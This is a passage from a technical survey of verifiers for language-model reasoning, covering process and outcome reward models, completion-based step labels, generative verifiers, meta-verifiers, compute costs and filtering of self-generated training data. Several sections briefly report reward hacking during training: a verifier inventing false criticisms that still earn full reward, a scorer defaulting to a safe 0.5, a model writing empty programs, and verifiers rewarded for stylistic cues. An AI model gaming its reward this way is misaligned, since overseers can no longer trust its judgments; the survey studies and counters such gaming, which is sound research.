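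The process verifier started as a copy of the outcome verifier, which had already been trained on 96 solutions to each of about 7,100 problems, so the experiment did not test the two kinds of label separately. The result mainly shows that 1,560 human-checked solutions added little to roughly 680,000 automatically labelled ones.

The outcome verifier also learned to judge single steps, although it was trained on outcome labels. Its judgments matched the human step labels 85% of the time, but matched the outcome labels only 77% of the time. Some of this difference is unsurprising, since a correct early step looks correct even if the solution later fails, but the researchers found similar results for the last step alone. They suspect that a model can recognise a correct step more easily than it can compute the final answer. They also caution that the result may depend on using mathematics problems,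 where bad reasoning seldom gives the right answer. Bad reasoning often gives the right answer on other tasks, such as StrategyQA.

### Step labels at a larger scale

In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) reached a different conclusion with far more labels and harder problems. The OpenAI team had a version of GPT-4 write solutions to MATH problems, collected about 800,000 step labels on 75,000 of these solutions, and published the labels as PRM800K. Labellers marked each step positive, negative or neutral (correct but making no progress), and usually stopped at the first negative step. They knew the final answer but did not see a worked solution. To qualify, they had to match the researchers' marks on at least 75% of 30 trial questions. Even so, Gupta and Joshi cite an estimate that about 20% of the labels are wrong.

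The team mostly collected labels for solutions that had wrong answers but high scores from its current process verifier, because the verifier had certainly made a mistake on each of them. It retrained the verifier after each round of labelling. In a smaller simulation, each label on solutions chosen this way appeared to be worth about 2.6 labels on randomly chosen solutions.

A process verifier scores every step, but best-of-N needs one score for the whole solution. Lightman and colleagues multiplied the probabilities that each step was correct. This slightly favors short solutions, since five steps at 0.98 each give 0.90 and twenty give 0.67. Using the lowest step score avoids this bias, but it performed about the same.

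With 1,860 candidates per problem, the process verifier chose a correct answer on 78.2% of 500 held-out MATH problems, while the outcome verifier was only slightly better than majority voting. Their training sets differed in size and in how the team had chosen the solutions, so the researchers ran a controlled comparison with smaller models. They used the large process verifier in place of human labellers and labelled the same solutions in three ways:

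- step by step, up to the first mistake;
- as a whole, correct only if every step passed;
- as a whole, correct if the final answer was right.

Verifiers trained on step labels did best with every amount of data. Those trained on whole-solution labels did better when the labels took the reasoning into account than when they depended only on the final answer. So outcome labels reduce accuracy both by treating bad reasoning as correct when it ends in the right answer and by not showing where mistakes occur.

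Lightman and colleagues think their result is compatible with that of Uesato and colleagues. In the controlled comparison, a small number of step labels did about as well as a large number of outcome labels, and a larger number of step labels did better.

### Step labels from completions

Human step labels are expensive, so several groups have tried to label steps automatically. An early method marked a step as correct if its intermediate result matched a number in a known solution. *Math-Shepherd* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) instead judges a step by how often solutions continued from it reach the reference answer. A model called the completer finishes the solution from that step several times, and an answer checker counts the completions that reach the reference answer.

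Suppose Jeff and Brad split 100 dollars, and Jeff gets four times as much as Brad, so the correct answer for Jeff's share is 80. One solution begins by calling Brad's money x and Jeff's 4x, and six of eight completions from that step reach 80. The step's soft label is the success rate, 6/8 = 0.75. Its hard label is 1, because at least one completion succeeded. Another solution begins by giving Brad the whole 100 dollars, and one of eight completions corrects the mistake and reaches 80. The soft label is 0.125, but the hard label is also 1, which marks a wrong step as correct.

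Wang and colleagues used hard labels from eight completions to train process verifiers on about 170,000 GSM8K solutions and 270,000 MATH solutions. They scored each solution by its weakest step. The table lists their results on one generator alongside those of the earlier studies. The generators and test problems differ between rows, so only figures in the same row are comparable.

| Test problems | Source of step labels | Majority voting | Outcome verifier | Process verifier |
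|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (Uesato and colleagues) | people | 77.7% | 85.2% | 85.9% |
| 234 recent exam questions (Lightman and colleagues) | people | 61.3% | 63.8% | 72.9% |
| GSM8K (Wang and colleagues) | completions | 88.0% | 91.8% | 93.2% |
| 500 MATH problems (Wang and colleagues) | completions | 39.4% | 40.4% | 44.5% |

Process verifiers gained little on GSM8K, perhaps because its solutions are short and mistakes are easier to locate. They were not always better on harder problems either. After Wang and colleagues improved a smaller generator with further training, the outcome verifier scored 41.3% on the MATH problems and the process verifier 41.1%, both below majority voting at 42.3%. The researchers believe their verifiers were no longer good enough for the improved generator.

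Completion labels are closer to outcome labels than the name "process verifier" suggests. The soft label estimates the share of solutions with a given beginning that reach the right answer, which is also what the token-level verifiers of 2021 would ideally predict. An outcome-trained verifier must infer this share from solutions that each show only one continuation, while the completer supplies eight from the same point. Some of the advantage of Wang and colleagues' verifiers may therefore come from more precise predictions of success rather than from direct information about whether a step is valid.

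### Noise in automatic step labels

Wang and colleagues marked 160 GSM8K steps by hand and found that hard labels from four completions were right 86% of the time. With more completions, their accuracy fell. A step gets a hard label of 1 if at least one completion succeeds, so each additional completion makes a wrong step more likely to get that label. If a completer recovers from a wrong step 10% of the time, the chance that the step is labeled 1 is 1 − 0.9⁴, or 34%, with four completions and 57% with eight.

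Using fewer completions creates the opposite error on hard problems. If the completer succeeds 10% of the time after a correct step, there is a 43% chance that all eight completions fail and the step gets a label of 0. Soft labels don't solve this, since both steps have a true success rate of 10%. The completer's success rate depends on the problem's difficulty and the completer's ability, as well as on the step.

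One of Wang and colleagues' showcase solutions seems to contain a recoverable wrong step. The problem concerns a sequence that starts at 18 and changes by d each time, and whose first six terms have the same sum as its first seven. The solution gives the sum of the first six terms as 108 + 30d, when it should be 108 + 15d. It still reaches the right final answer, −18, probably because the same error in the other sum cancels it out. The process verifier gave this step a score of 0.85. On the problem as a whole, it still did better than the outcome verifier, which ranked a solution with the wrong answer higher.

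Models that correct themselves make the labels less reliable. *Beyond the First Error* (2025) points out that a completer may fix an earlier mistake, so that the wrong step gets credit for the correction. The labels also take a lot of computing time to produce. In that study, generating eight completions for each of nearly a million steps took about 23,000 A100 hours, or 83 seconds per step. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) adjusts the labels for self-correction and refines them repeatedly, so that they depend less on a single completer. *SCAN* (2025) also treats completion labels as noisy and trains the verifier to tolerate their errors.

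*The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) compared how well verifiers located errors in solutions after training on labels from three sources. Human labels gave the best results with the least data, 264,000 examples. Labels from a language model that judged the steps directly came second, with 860,000 examples, and completion labels came last despite having the largest training set. Wang and colleagues, however, had found their completion labels better than PRM800K for choosing answers to MATH problems. Their verifiers had the advantage of training on more solutions, written by models like the generators they later judged. The tasks also differed. A forecast of success is useful for choosing an answer, but less so for locating errors, because it can stay high after a mistake that a model can easily repair.

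Another approach is to create errors deliberately. Kwon, Yoon and Hwang (2026), in *SAFE*, used questions that require combining facts from several documents. They first removed the 3% to 14% of questions in each dataset for which they could find no fully supported path to the official answer. A model then inserted errors into 3,900 sound solutions to produce 7,600 faulty ones, each with a known error at a known step. Inserted errors may not resemble the mistakes a generator makes on its own, so they added 848 examples based on errors that their first verifier had handled badly.

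Formal proof checkers offer stricter labels. *LeanPRM* (2026) translates each step into Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs, and labels the step by whether Lean accepts it. In one case, a step correctly used the fact that x − y divides xᵐ − yᵐ, but the translation named the relevant theorem in a form that the installed library did not accept, so the step got the label "incorrect".

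Some disagreements between step labels come from different definitions of a correct step. *LeanPRM* marks the first unjustified step as wrong. ProcessBench, a common test of error-finding, counts a missing justification as an error only if it affects the validity of the solution. The *LeanPRM* researchers suspect that this difference explains most of their verifier's shortfall on ProcessBench, though they have not tested it directly. A step that states a true result without proving it is wrong under the *LeanPRM* rule, but right under the *Math-Shepherd* rule if at least one completion reaches the reference answer.

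## Verifiers that score and verifiers that write out a check

Verifiers trained from 2021 to 2023 read a solution and returned a score for the whole solution or for each step. Since 2024, researchers have also trained verifiers to write out a check of the solution before giving a verdict. A verifier that gives its verdict as text is called a generative verifier. Written checks can catch mistakes that a single reading misses, but writing them can take more computation than writing the solutions.

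### The classifier and its loss

A verifier that only returns a number is a classifier. It takes a logit z, usually that of a reserved vocabulary entry as in 2021, and converts it into a score between 0 and 1:

r = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The usual loss is binary cross-entropy. For a single solution it equals

−log r if the label is "correct", and −log(1 − r) if the label is "incorrect".

Cobbe and colleagues used squared error instead, which can never exceed 1 for scores in this range. Cross-entropy has no upper limit, so it punishes confident mistakes more heavily. If a wrong solution gets a score of 0.9, the squared error is 0.81 and the cross-entropy is 2.3. At a score of 0.999, the squared error is still only 1.0, but the cross-entropy is 6.9. (Some developers train on pairs of solutions instead, so that the better one gets the higher score.)

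### The probability of "Yes"

In *Generative Verifiers*, Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues (2024) proposed GenRM, which uses a language model's ordinary output as the score. In its simplest form, the verifier is given a problem, a solution and then the question "Is the answer correct (Yes/No)?" The score is the probability it assigns to "Yes" as the next token. The loss is −log p(Yes) for a correct solution and −log p(No) for an incorrect one.

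This is almost the same as the classifier. If the model gives negligible probability to every token except "Yes" and "No", then p(Yes) equals the formula for r with z = z_Yes − z_No, and the loss is again binary cross-entropy. This verifier did about as well as a classifier or slightly better. Its advantage is that it can write text before it answers, because it remains an ordinary language model.

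In the second form of GenRM, the verifier first writes a check of the solution, step by step, and then answers the question. The score is the probability of "Yes" given the problem, the solution and the check. Checks of the same solution can differ, because the model samples them at random. Zhang and colleagues therefore sampled K checks, v₁ to v_K, and averaged the results:

score = (1/K) · Σ p(Yes | problem, solution, v_k)

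They usually set K to 32. They call this majority voting, but an average contains more information than a vote. A solution that passes 20 of 32 checks and one that passes all 32 would both pass a majority vote, while the average ranks the second higher. A classifier run 32 times would produce the same number each time.

In one GSM8K test problem, Tim cancels a $60 cable package. He takes Netflix for $10 a month, plus Hulu and Disney Plus, which normally cost $10 each but are 20% cheaper as a bundle. A candidate solution priced the bundle at 80% of $10, or $8, for a total of $18 and a saving of $42. But the two services cost $10 each, so the bundle costs 80% of $20, or $16, and Tim pays $26 and saves $34.

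The classifier gave this wrong solution a score of 0.999. The generative verifier wrote that the bundle should cost $16, corrected the later steps to match, and answered "No". Its average score over 32 checks was 0.0015, so the probability of "Yes" was at most 5% in every check.

The checks agreed less on another problem, in which Carol spends 4 hours writing a song, 2 hours recording it and 90 minutes editing it. The solution divided 90 minutes by 7.5 hours to get the share of time spent editing, and answered 12% instead of 20%. The classifier gave this solution a score of 0.84. The generative verifier gave it 0.25, about what eight acceptances in 32 checks would produce. The one check that the paper prints in full reached the right verdict, but it wrongly marked the sum 4 + 2 + 1.5 = 7.5 hours as incorrect and then gave the same sum as the correction.

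### Making checks to learn from

To create training examples for such a verifier, Zhang and colleagues had Gemini 1.0 Pro, a Google model, write checks of its own GSM8K solutions. Each prompt contained the problem, the solution to check and, as a reference, another model-written solution that had reached the right answer. They kept a check only if its verdict matched the outcome label.

They also dropped all of a solution's checks unless more than half agreed with the label. If most checks disagree with a label, the label may be wrong.

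Filtering checks by verdict works poorly without a reference solution in the prompt, because a guess is right half the time. Suppose the model judges a solution properly in 40% of its checks and guesses in the other 60%. The filter keeps all of the first group and half of the second, so 30 of every 70 checks it keeps, or 43%, are lucky guesses. With a reference solution, the model can compare the two solutions and has less need to guess.

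The reference solution appears only in the prompts for writing the checks. Zhang and colleagues removed it from the verifier's training examples because the verifier would not have one for a new problem. A verifier trained with the reference could also have learned just to compare answers.

The reference still seems to have influenced how the verifier works. The prompts gave the reference under the heading "Expected Answer", and in many of the printed checks the trained verifier writes its own "Expected Answer" for a step and compares the solution with it. Zhou and colleagues saw models with no special training do the same.

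The verifier also learned to solve problems. Its joint loss was

L = L_verify + λ · L_solve

where both terms are the ordinary next-token loss, the first on checks and verdicts and the second on correct solutions. Zhang and colleagues set λ to 1/4 for GSM8K. Adding the second term improved verification on every task they tried, but adding too much solution data made it worse. The benefit also went the other way. A model trained on checks as well as solutions solved more problems in at least one of its attempts than a model trained only on solutions.

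### Results on GSM8K

Gemini 1.0 Pro solved 73% of the GSM8K test problems with one attempt each. A generative verifier built on Gemma2-9B, a much smaller open model, raised this to 93.4% by choosing among 16 attempts per problem. This was a strong result in 2024, although GPT-5 has since done better without a verifier.

A classifier would have achieved most of the same improvement. The generative verifier matched the classifier's best accuracy with only about a sixth fewer candidates. Its advantage over an untrained judge was larger. The trained Gemma verifiers did better than Gemini 1.0 Pro, a more capable model, prompted to do the same kind of check.

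The verifier performed clearly better when its training checks were of higher quality. The conference version of *Generative Verifiers* (Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues, 2025) reports that a Gemma-7B verifier reached 91.7% when the prompts used to produce the training checks included a reference solution and 87.8% when they did not, which means the reference removed about a third of the failures. Accuracy also rose as the number of training checks per solution went from one to two to four. The researchers suspect that with several checks of each solution, the verifier is less likely to learn the errors in any one of them.

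Zhang and colleagues also tried two simple text tasks, sorting words and joining their last letters, for which a program could write error-free training checks. The share of tasks solved rose from 5% to 45.3%, close to what a perfect verifier would have achieved choosing from the same candidates. This suggests that errors in the synthetic checks partly limited the verifier's performance on mathematics.

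### Rewarding the verdict

A verifier that learns by imitation needs good checks to imitate, and if no available model can verify hard problems well, none can write good checks for them. Shi and Jin (2025), in *Heimdall*, therefore trained a verifier by reinforcement learning, in which a model writes its own outputs and training makes the highly rewarded ones more likely. Their verifier wrote a check and a verdict, and earned +1 if the verdict matched the outcome label and −1 otherwise. The reward did not depend on the content of the check, so accepting a right answer with bad reasoning also earned +1.

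Shi and Jin used 16 solutions to each competition problem and left out problems whose solutions were all right or all wrong. On those problems, the verifier could get the full reward by recognising that a problem was easy or hard, without finding any error. Putting these problems back in made the verifier less accurate, and the difference grew as training continued.

Shi and Jin tested the verifier on solutions to AIME, an American high-school competition. Its accuracy on the 2024 problems rose from 62.5% to 94.5% during training, and the checks grew longer. The majority verdict of 64 checks was right 97.5% of the time. These figures somewhat overstate the verifier's accuracy, because Shi and Jin used the 2024 problems to choose which version of the verifier to keep. On the 2025 problems, repeated checking reached 96.0%. More checks did not remove the remaining errors, because the verifier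 made them consistently.

*Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) applies the same kind of reward to a model that judges its own solutions. *V₁* (2026) trains one model to write programs and to score them from 0 to 1. At first, the model learned to give every program a safe score of about 0.5. The researchers prevented this by rewarding only scores within 0.2 of the truth. They also found that training on pairs of wrong programs could lead the model to write empty ones, presumably because an empty program is easy to score correctly, so they include at least one correct program in every pair.

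### Rewarding the reasons

A proof usually has no final answer to compare with a reference. For *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in a report on that model, collected 17,503 contest problems that ask for proofs and had mathematicians score a sample of machine-written proofs. A complete and rigorous proof got 1, a proof with minor errors or omissions got 0.5, and a fundamentally flawed one got 0. The verifier, at the Chinese company DeepSeek, learned to list a proof's faults and then give a score s′. If the mathematicians' score was s, its reward was

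R = R_format · (1 − |s′ − s|)

where R_format is 1 if the response has the required layout and 0 otherwise.

A verifier can earn this reward in full with a false criticism. Suppose a proof deserves 0 because of a gap in its fifth step. A verifier that invents a fault in the second step and scores the proof 0 still earns the full reward. The false criticism in the check of Carol's hours was a small case of the same problem.

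Shao and colleagues closed the loophole with a second model, the meta-verifier, which reads the proof and the verifier's criticisms. It judges whether the faults exist and whether they justify the score. Mathematicians first graded a set of the verifier's analyses, and the meta-verifier learned from those grades by the same kind of reinforcement learning. The verifier's reward then became

R = R_format · (1 − |s′ − s|) · R_meta

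where R_meta is the meta-verifier's grade for the analysis. An invented fault now earns nothing if the meta-verifier recognises it, even when the score is right.

With the new reward, the meta-verifier's average quality rating of the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the verifier's own scores remained as accurate as before. Because the verifier was trained to raise the meta-verifier's rating, some of the improvement may come from criticisms that it rates highly but that aren't true.

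The meta-verifier also let the researchers label new proofs automatically. The verifier analyses each proof many times, and the meta-verifier reviews every analysis that reports a fault. If the meta-verifier confirms enough of the analyses that give the lowest score, the proof gets that score. If it confirms none of the reported faults, the proof gets a score of 1. The researchers discard the remaining proofs or send them to experts. This works because repeated analysis is more likely to find a real fault, and confirming a reported fault is easier than finding one. In the last two rounds of training, these automatic labels replaced human ones entirely.

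Shao and colleagues then used the verifier to train a proof generator. When they had asked the generator to assess its own proofs, it tended to call them correct even when the verifier easily found flaws. So they trained it to write a proof followed by a self-assessment, with a weight of 0.76 on the proof's score and 0.24 on the assessment's. A generator that writes a worthless proof receives a reward of 0.24 if it accurately describes the flaws and 0 if it claims the proof is perfect.

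For the hardest problems, the finished generator wrote 64 proofs and analysed each one 64 times. It then revised the best proofs for up to 16 rounds, stopping early if one passed all 64 analyses. Human experts judged that the system solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. On the 2024 Putnam, an American undergraduate competition, it scored 118 out of 120, compared with 90 for the best human entrant. These results are for the whole system, so they don't separate the verifier's contribution from the generator's.

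### Testing a reward for reasons

Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested the two kinds of reward separately in *AdvancedMathBench*. They trained a 35-billion-parameter model to judge university-level proofs. Their meta-verifier compared the verifier's reasons with an expert's analysis of the same proof, which should make it harder to fool than DeepSeek's. The table gives the results on 94 proofs held out of training. As before, a and b are the rates at which a verifier accepts correct and wrong solutions. Each row beginning with a plus sign adds one change to the row above it.

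| Verifier | a | b | a/b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model before training | 76.1% | 48.4% | 1.6 |
| Reward for the verdict only | 65.5% | 32.7% | 2.0 |
| Reward for verdict and reasons | 66.1% | 27.9% | 2.4 |
| + more expert-marked proofs | 56.8% | 20.2% | 2.8 |
| + repaired proofs as correct examples | 81.4% | 23.0% | 3.5 |
| + all of eight checks must accept | 79.4% | 15.0% | 5.3 |
| GPT-5.5, without this training | 63.2% | 20.0% | 3.2 |

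Rewarding the reasons lowered b by 4.8 points, but that is a difference of fewer than five proofs in this small sample. The changes to the training data had larger effects. Most of the expert-marked proofs were flawed, so adding more of them made the verifier reject too many proofs. Kong and colleagues corrected this by having models repair flawed proofs and adding about 1,200 of the repaired proofs as correct examples. The comparison with GPT-5.5 favors their verifier, because it may have trained on other proofs of the same problems.

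The last change shows that repeated checks of the same proof usually agree. Of the correct proofs, 79.4% passed all eight checks, as did 15.0% of the wrong ones. If the checks were independent, only 19% of correct proofs (0.814⁸) and almost no wrong ones would have passed. The extra checks could therefore remove only some of the verifier's false acceptances.

Kong and colleagues also measured how often models reject a wrong proof for the right reason. On a larger set of 888 proofs, GPT-5.5 rejected 73.3% of the wrong ones, but it rejected only 55.1% for reasons that agreed well enough with the experts'. About a quarter of its correct rejections gave wrong or incomplete reasons.

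### Stricter or more accurate?

A verifier can score better on proofs without getting better at mathematics. In *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection*, Mahdavi, Kisacanin and colleagues (2025) trained a 30-billion-parameter model on about 3,000 human-graded proofs, rewarding only its verdicts. On 204 proofs from recent contests, training raised the share of accepted proofs that were correct from 22.9% to 54.0%, but a different prompt raised it to 57.6% without training.

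The researchers then tested the same verifier on solutions to 19 hard problems with known final answers, using equal numbers of right and wrong solutions. Before training, it accepted 67.4% of the right solutions, and 60.4% of the solutions it accepted were right. After training, it accepted only 17.2% of the right solutions, and 62.6% of those it accepted were right, a change within the noise. The verifier had become much stricter but only slightly better at telling right solutions from wrong ones, with a/b in the earlier formula rising from 1.5 to 1.7.

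Mahdavi and colleagues suspect that it learned to spot stylistic faults, such as missing justifications, and to adjust how often it accepts a proof. The training data may have encouraged this. On test proofs from the same collection, they tried a rule that ignores the mathematics. It accepts a proof only if the proof contains a line of three dashes and the problem doesn't contain the word "triangle". The rule was right 65.1% of the time, more often than GPT-4.1. Models often failed at geometry, and OpenAI's reasoning models, which wrote more correct proofs than the others, used the dashes to separate sections. The researchers think that more training, on harder proofs, might teach a verifier to judge the mathematics itself.

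### What written checks cost

A classifier reads each solution once and writes nothing. A generative verifier writes a check that may be longer than the solution, often many times over. Singhi, Bansal and colleagues (2025), in *When To Solve, When To Verify*, calculate the cost of S solutions with V checks each as

C = S · (1 + λV)

where the unit is the cost of writing one solution and λ is the length of a check relative to a solution. (This λ has nothing to do with the one in the joint loss.) The formula assumes that the same model writes both. With 16 solutions, 32 checks of each and checks twice as long as solutions, the cost is 16 × 65 = 1,040. For the same computation, a system could write 1,040 solutions and take a majority vote.

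Comparisons that ignore the computation used for written checks make generative verifiers look better than they are. Singhi and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B to check its own solutions to MATH problems. With 32 checks per solution, it needed only a quarter as many solutions as majority voting to reach the same accuracy. But once they counted the checks, it needed eight times as much computation to match majority voting, and 128 times as much to beat voting's best result by 3.8%. A newer reasoning model, QwQ-32B, needed four times as much to match voting and 16 times as much for a gain of 2.5%. Majority voting stops improving after about 128 solutions, so written checks are worth using when plenty of computation is available.

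Training let the Llama verifier reach the same accuracy as the untrained model with up to 16 times less computation. Singhi and colleagues also found that as the computing budget grows, the best number of solutions grows faster than the best number of checks per solution. They estimate that a system with ten times the budget should write about 3.7 times as many solutions and run about 2.5 times as many checks on each.

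Montgomery, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Budget-aware Test-time Scaling via Discriminative Verification*, compared Shi and Jin's generative verifier with a small classifier on the 2025 AIME problems. Scoring 32 solutions with the classifier added 2% to the compute used to write them. Writing one check of each solution with the generative verifier added more than 150%, about 76 times as much as the classifier. Much of that difference comes from size, since the generative verifier has 32 billion parameters and the classifier has 1.5 billion. If compute is proportional to size, the generative verifier would still use three to four times as much compute as a classifier of the same size.

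Used alone, the classifier picked the right answer from 32 solutions 60.8% of the time, compared with 66.6% for majority voting. Combining its scores with the vote gave 69.1%. With equal compute, this combination beat the generative verifier until the budget exceeded roughly the compute needed to write 35 solutions. Above that, the generative verifier did better if it checked each solution twice. With larger budgets, Shi and Jin reached 83.3% on the same competition with the same generator, which solved 54.2% of the problems in a single attempt.

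Majority voting cannot replace a verifier for proofs, because proofs have no final answers to count. DeepSeek's search generated 4,096 analyses of its first 64 proofs before revising any of them.

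## Filtering synthetic solutions before training

Developers who filter training data check the solutions once, whereas a system that checks its answers at inference time must do so for every new problem. After training on the filtered data, the model can answer in a single attempt. This filtering method is called rejection sampling, and developers can repeat it, using the improved model to write the solutions for the next round.

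Studies of this loop disagree about how much the filter matters, partly because they use different filters. Many use an answer checker. Others use a prompted verifier, a language model instructed to judge solutions but not trained for the task. Fewer use a trained verifier.

### V-STaR

Eric Zelikman and colleagues introduced an early version of the loop, STaR (Self-Taught Reasoner), in 2022. The model writes one solution to each training problem, an answer checker keeps those that reach the reference answer, and the model trains on them before starting again. Rejection-sampling fine-tuning, which Zheng Yuan and colleagues introduced in 2023, samples many solutions to each problem, adds the correct ones to the human-written solutions and trains only once. Both methods discard the wrong solutions, which make up most of the model's output on hard problems.

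In *V-STaR*, Hosseini, Yuan and colleagues (2024) used the wrong solutions to help train a verifier. They worked with Meta's Llama 2 and Code Llama models, at 7 and 13 billion parameters, on GSM8K and on MBPP, a collection of short Python programming tasks. In each of three rounds, the generator wrote 16 solutions to every training problem, and an answer checker labelled them as correct or incorrect. The researchers added the correct solutions to the generator's training data and all the solutions to the verifier's. They then trained a new generator from the original pretrained model, using all the generator data collected so far, to write the next round's solutions.

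V-STaR trains its final verifier on the solutions from all three rounds, so the wrong examples come from increasingly good generators, whose mistakes should be harder to spot. In the standard version, only the answer checker filters the generator's training data. The verifier is used only at test time, to choose among 64 candidates.

The verifier learns from pairs of solutions to the same problem. In one GSM8K problem, Andy walks 50 meters from his house to school, comes back, and then walks to the market. He walks 140 meters in total, and the question is how far the market is from the house. One solution subtracts 100 meters for the round trip to school and answers 40. Another subtracts only 50 and answers 90. The first is the preferred solution, y⁺, and the second is the rejected one, y⁻.

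The loss comes from direct preference optimisation, or DPO, a method that other researchers developed for training models on people's preferences. The verifier V starts as a copy of a fine-tuned language model G, which stays fixed. For a solution y to a problem x, let

r(x, y) = β · log( V(y|x) / G(y|x) )

where V(y|x) and G(y|x) are the probabilities that the two models give to the solution as text, and β is a constant. A positive r means that training has made the solution more probable, and a negative r means that it has made it less probable. The loss for a pair is

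−log σ( r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) )

where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), the same function that turns a classifier's logit into a score. At the start, both values of r are 0 and the loss is log 2, or 0.69. Suppose training makes the correct solution ten times more probable and the wrong one ten times less probable. With β = 0.1, the loss falls to 0.49.

If the generator always solves a problem, that problem provides no pairs because there is no wrong solution to reject, but problems it never solves still provide some because the human-written solution counts as correct. When the verifier is used, its score for a candidate solution y to problem x is V(y|x), so it needs no special output to indicate whether the solution is correct.

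Hosseini and colleagues trained a verifier to give correct solutions more probability relative to wrong ones. After a small number of training steps, it began to get worse at solving problems itself, while its choices among candidates kept improving. This can happen because the loss can fall even when both solutions in a pair become less probable, as long as the wrong one's probability falls more.

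They also trained a classifier like Cobbe and colleagues' on the same data. On GSM8K, it did not make good use of more than four candidates, whereas the 2021 classifiers had improved up to about 400. Both newer verifiers used LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that keeps the original parameters fixed and trains a small set of added ones. This may partly explain the classifier's poor result.

Across all its tests, V-STaR improved accuracy over earlier self-training and verifier methods by 6 to 17 percentage points in mathematics and 4 to 12 in programming. On GSM8K, the 7-billion-parameter model with a verifier choosing among its solutions did better than the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 with eight worked examples in its prompt. V-STaR had 64 attempts per problem and the self-training methods had only one, so its gains over them include the usual benefit of best-of-N. Collecting 48 solutions per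 problem over three rounds worked better than collecting the same number in one round, so repeating the loop itself helped. On MBPP, later rounds improved the verifier more than the generator, and a fourth round added only 0.3 points.

Hosseini and colleagues then tried the trained verifier as a second filter. In each round on MBPP, the generator wrote 64 programs per task, and the researchers labelled them by running the tests. They kept only the eight passing programs with the highest verifier scores, along with at most as many failing programs for training the verifier. After three rounds, the system solved 53.2% of the test tasks with best-of-64 and 46.3% with a single attempt. The researchers concluded that the extra filter gave no substantial gain and that the method was simpler without it.

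The verifier could add little in this test because its pass/fail training labels gave it no direct information about which passing programs were better. Selecting the highest-scoring programs may also have made the set less varied. Hosseini and colleagues did not repeat the experiment in mathematics, where an answer checker lets more bad reasoning through.

### A model that filters its own solutions

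Lee and Liang (2026), in *Self-Verified Distillation*, tested whether a model can improve by judging its own solutions to questions without reference answers. They mainly used Qwen3-4B, a small open model from Alibaba already trained extensively on reasoning. The model wrote up to eight candidate solutions for each of 53,125 mathematics questions, 26,041 science questions and 9,168 programming questions. It was then prompted to verify them, with no training as a verifier.

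Each candidate solution had to pass a series of checks. First, the model read only the solution, guessed what question it answered, and compared that guess with the real question to catch solutions to the wrong problem. Next, it looked for factual, arithmetic and logical errors. Finally, it worked out its own solution and judged whether the candidate was complete and correct. The researchers repeated each check up to five times and accepted a candidate only if it passed every time. The model then trained on the first accepted solution to each question.

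The table shows some of the settings tested. AIME26 is the 2026 AIME, HMMT is another high-school mathematics competition, and GPQA Diamond is a set of difficult science questions. The last two columns show results on two sets of programming problems from LiveCodeBench. All scores are for a single attempt, averaged over several runs.

| Training data for Qwen3-4B | AIME26 | HMMT | GPQA Diamond | Code v5 | Code v6 |
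|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (initial model) | 59.3% | 39.3% | 50.8% | 45.1% | 37.5% |
| Unfiltered solutions | 62.3% | 41.0% | 56.1% | 43.0% | 36.4% |
| 1 candidate, each check once | 63.7% | 41.3% | 55.1% | 46.4% | 39.4% |
| 1 candidate, each check 5 times | 60.3% | 41.3% | 55.1% | 48.9% | 41.6% |
| 8 candidates, each check once | 61.0% | 44.7% | 54.5% | 46.2% | 39.2% |
| 8 candidates, each check 3 times | 61.0% | 45.7% | 53.9% | 45.5% | 44.2% |
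| 8 candidates, each check 5 times | 69.3% | 46.0% | 60.4% | 49.0% | 41.9% |

With eight candidates and the strictest filter, accuracy rose by 10.0 points on AIME26 and 6.7 on HMMT. Training on unfiltered solutions raised accuracy by 3.0 and 1.7 points, so filtering added the other 7.0 and 5.0.

The AIME26 result is less certain than it looks. The other eight filtered settings scored between 60.3% and 64.0%, about the same as unfiltered data. A year's AIME has only 30 problems, and averaging over ten runs doesn't remove the effect of chance in which problems were chosen or how one training run turned out. The strictest filter helped much less on the four collections of mathematics problems that Lee and Liang used for validation, where the average gain was 5.0 points with it and 3.8 without any filter.

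On HMMT, the number of candidates mattered more than the strictness of the filter. All three settings with eight candidates scored above 44%, and no setting with one or four did. More candidates help even though only one solution per question enters the training set, because more questions end up with a solution that passes the filter. If the filter accepts 20% of candidates for a hard question, that question has a 20% chance of inclusion with one candidate and an 83% chance with eight. A strict filter with few candidates therefore removes many of the hard questions from the training set.

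Programming shows the reverse pattern. One candidate with strict checks did nearly as well as eight, while four candidates with each check run once left the two programming scores slightly lower than before training, at 44.8% and 35.2%. Training on unfiltered solutions also lowered both scores, which is the study's clearest evidence that training on its own mistakes can make a model worse. Filtering did not consistently help in science. In six of the nine filtered settings, the model scored lower on GPQA Diamond than it did after training on unfiltered data.

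Lee and Liang also tried replacing the series of checks with a single question about whether the answer was correct, again asked five times. The model then reached 64.7% on AIME26 and 43.7% on HMMT. They attribute the better results of the full series to its different kinds of check, but it also used 20 calls per candidate instead of five, so some of the advantage may come from the extra computation.

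Keeping every accepted solution, instead of only the first for each question, reduced the average gain on the two competitions from 8.4 points to 4.9. Easy questions have more accepted solutions, so keeping every solution makes the training set easier on average.

The same procedure improved other sizes of Qwen3. The 8-billion-parameter model rose from 62.0% to 64.7% on AIME26 and from 42.3% to 48.7% on HMMT. The smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, gained about three points on both tests but lost 0.9 points on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge. A weaker model produces fewer good solutions and is worse at identifying them.

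### The same checks at use

Lee and Liang also ran the checks at inference time, on the untrained model. For each competition problem, the model wrote up to eight candidate solutions and returned one that passed. The first check takes two calls and the other two take one each, so checking eight candidates five times takes up to 8 × 4 × 5 = 160 calls. Writing the candidates takes up to eight more, for a maximum of 168 calls per problem.

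With up to 168 calls per problem, Qwen3-4B scored 68.0% on AIME26 and 45.3% on HMMT. The model trained on filtered data scored 69.3% and 46.0% with one call. Training also did slightly better in three of the four comparisons at the other model sizes. The exception was the 8-billion-parameter model on AIME26, which scored 67.7% with checking during inference and 64.7% with training. Most of these differences are too small to show that either method is more accurate, but the results show that training can give a model roughly the whole benefit of the checks.

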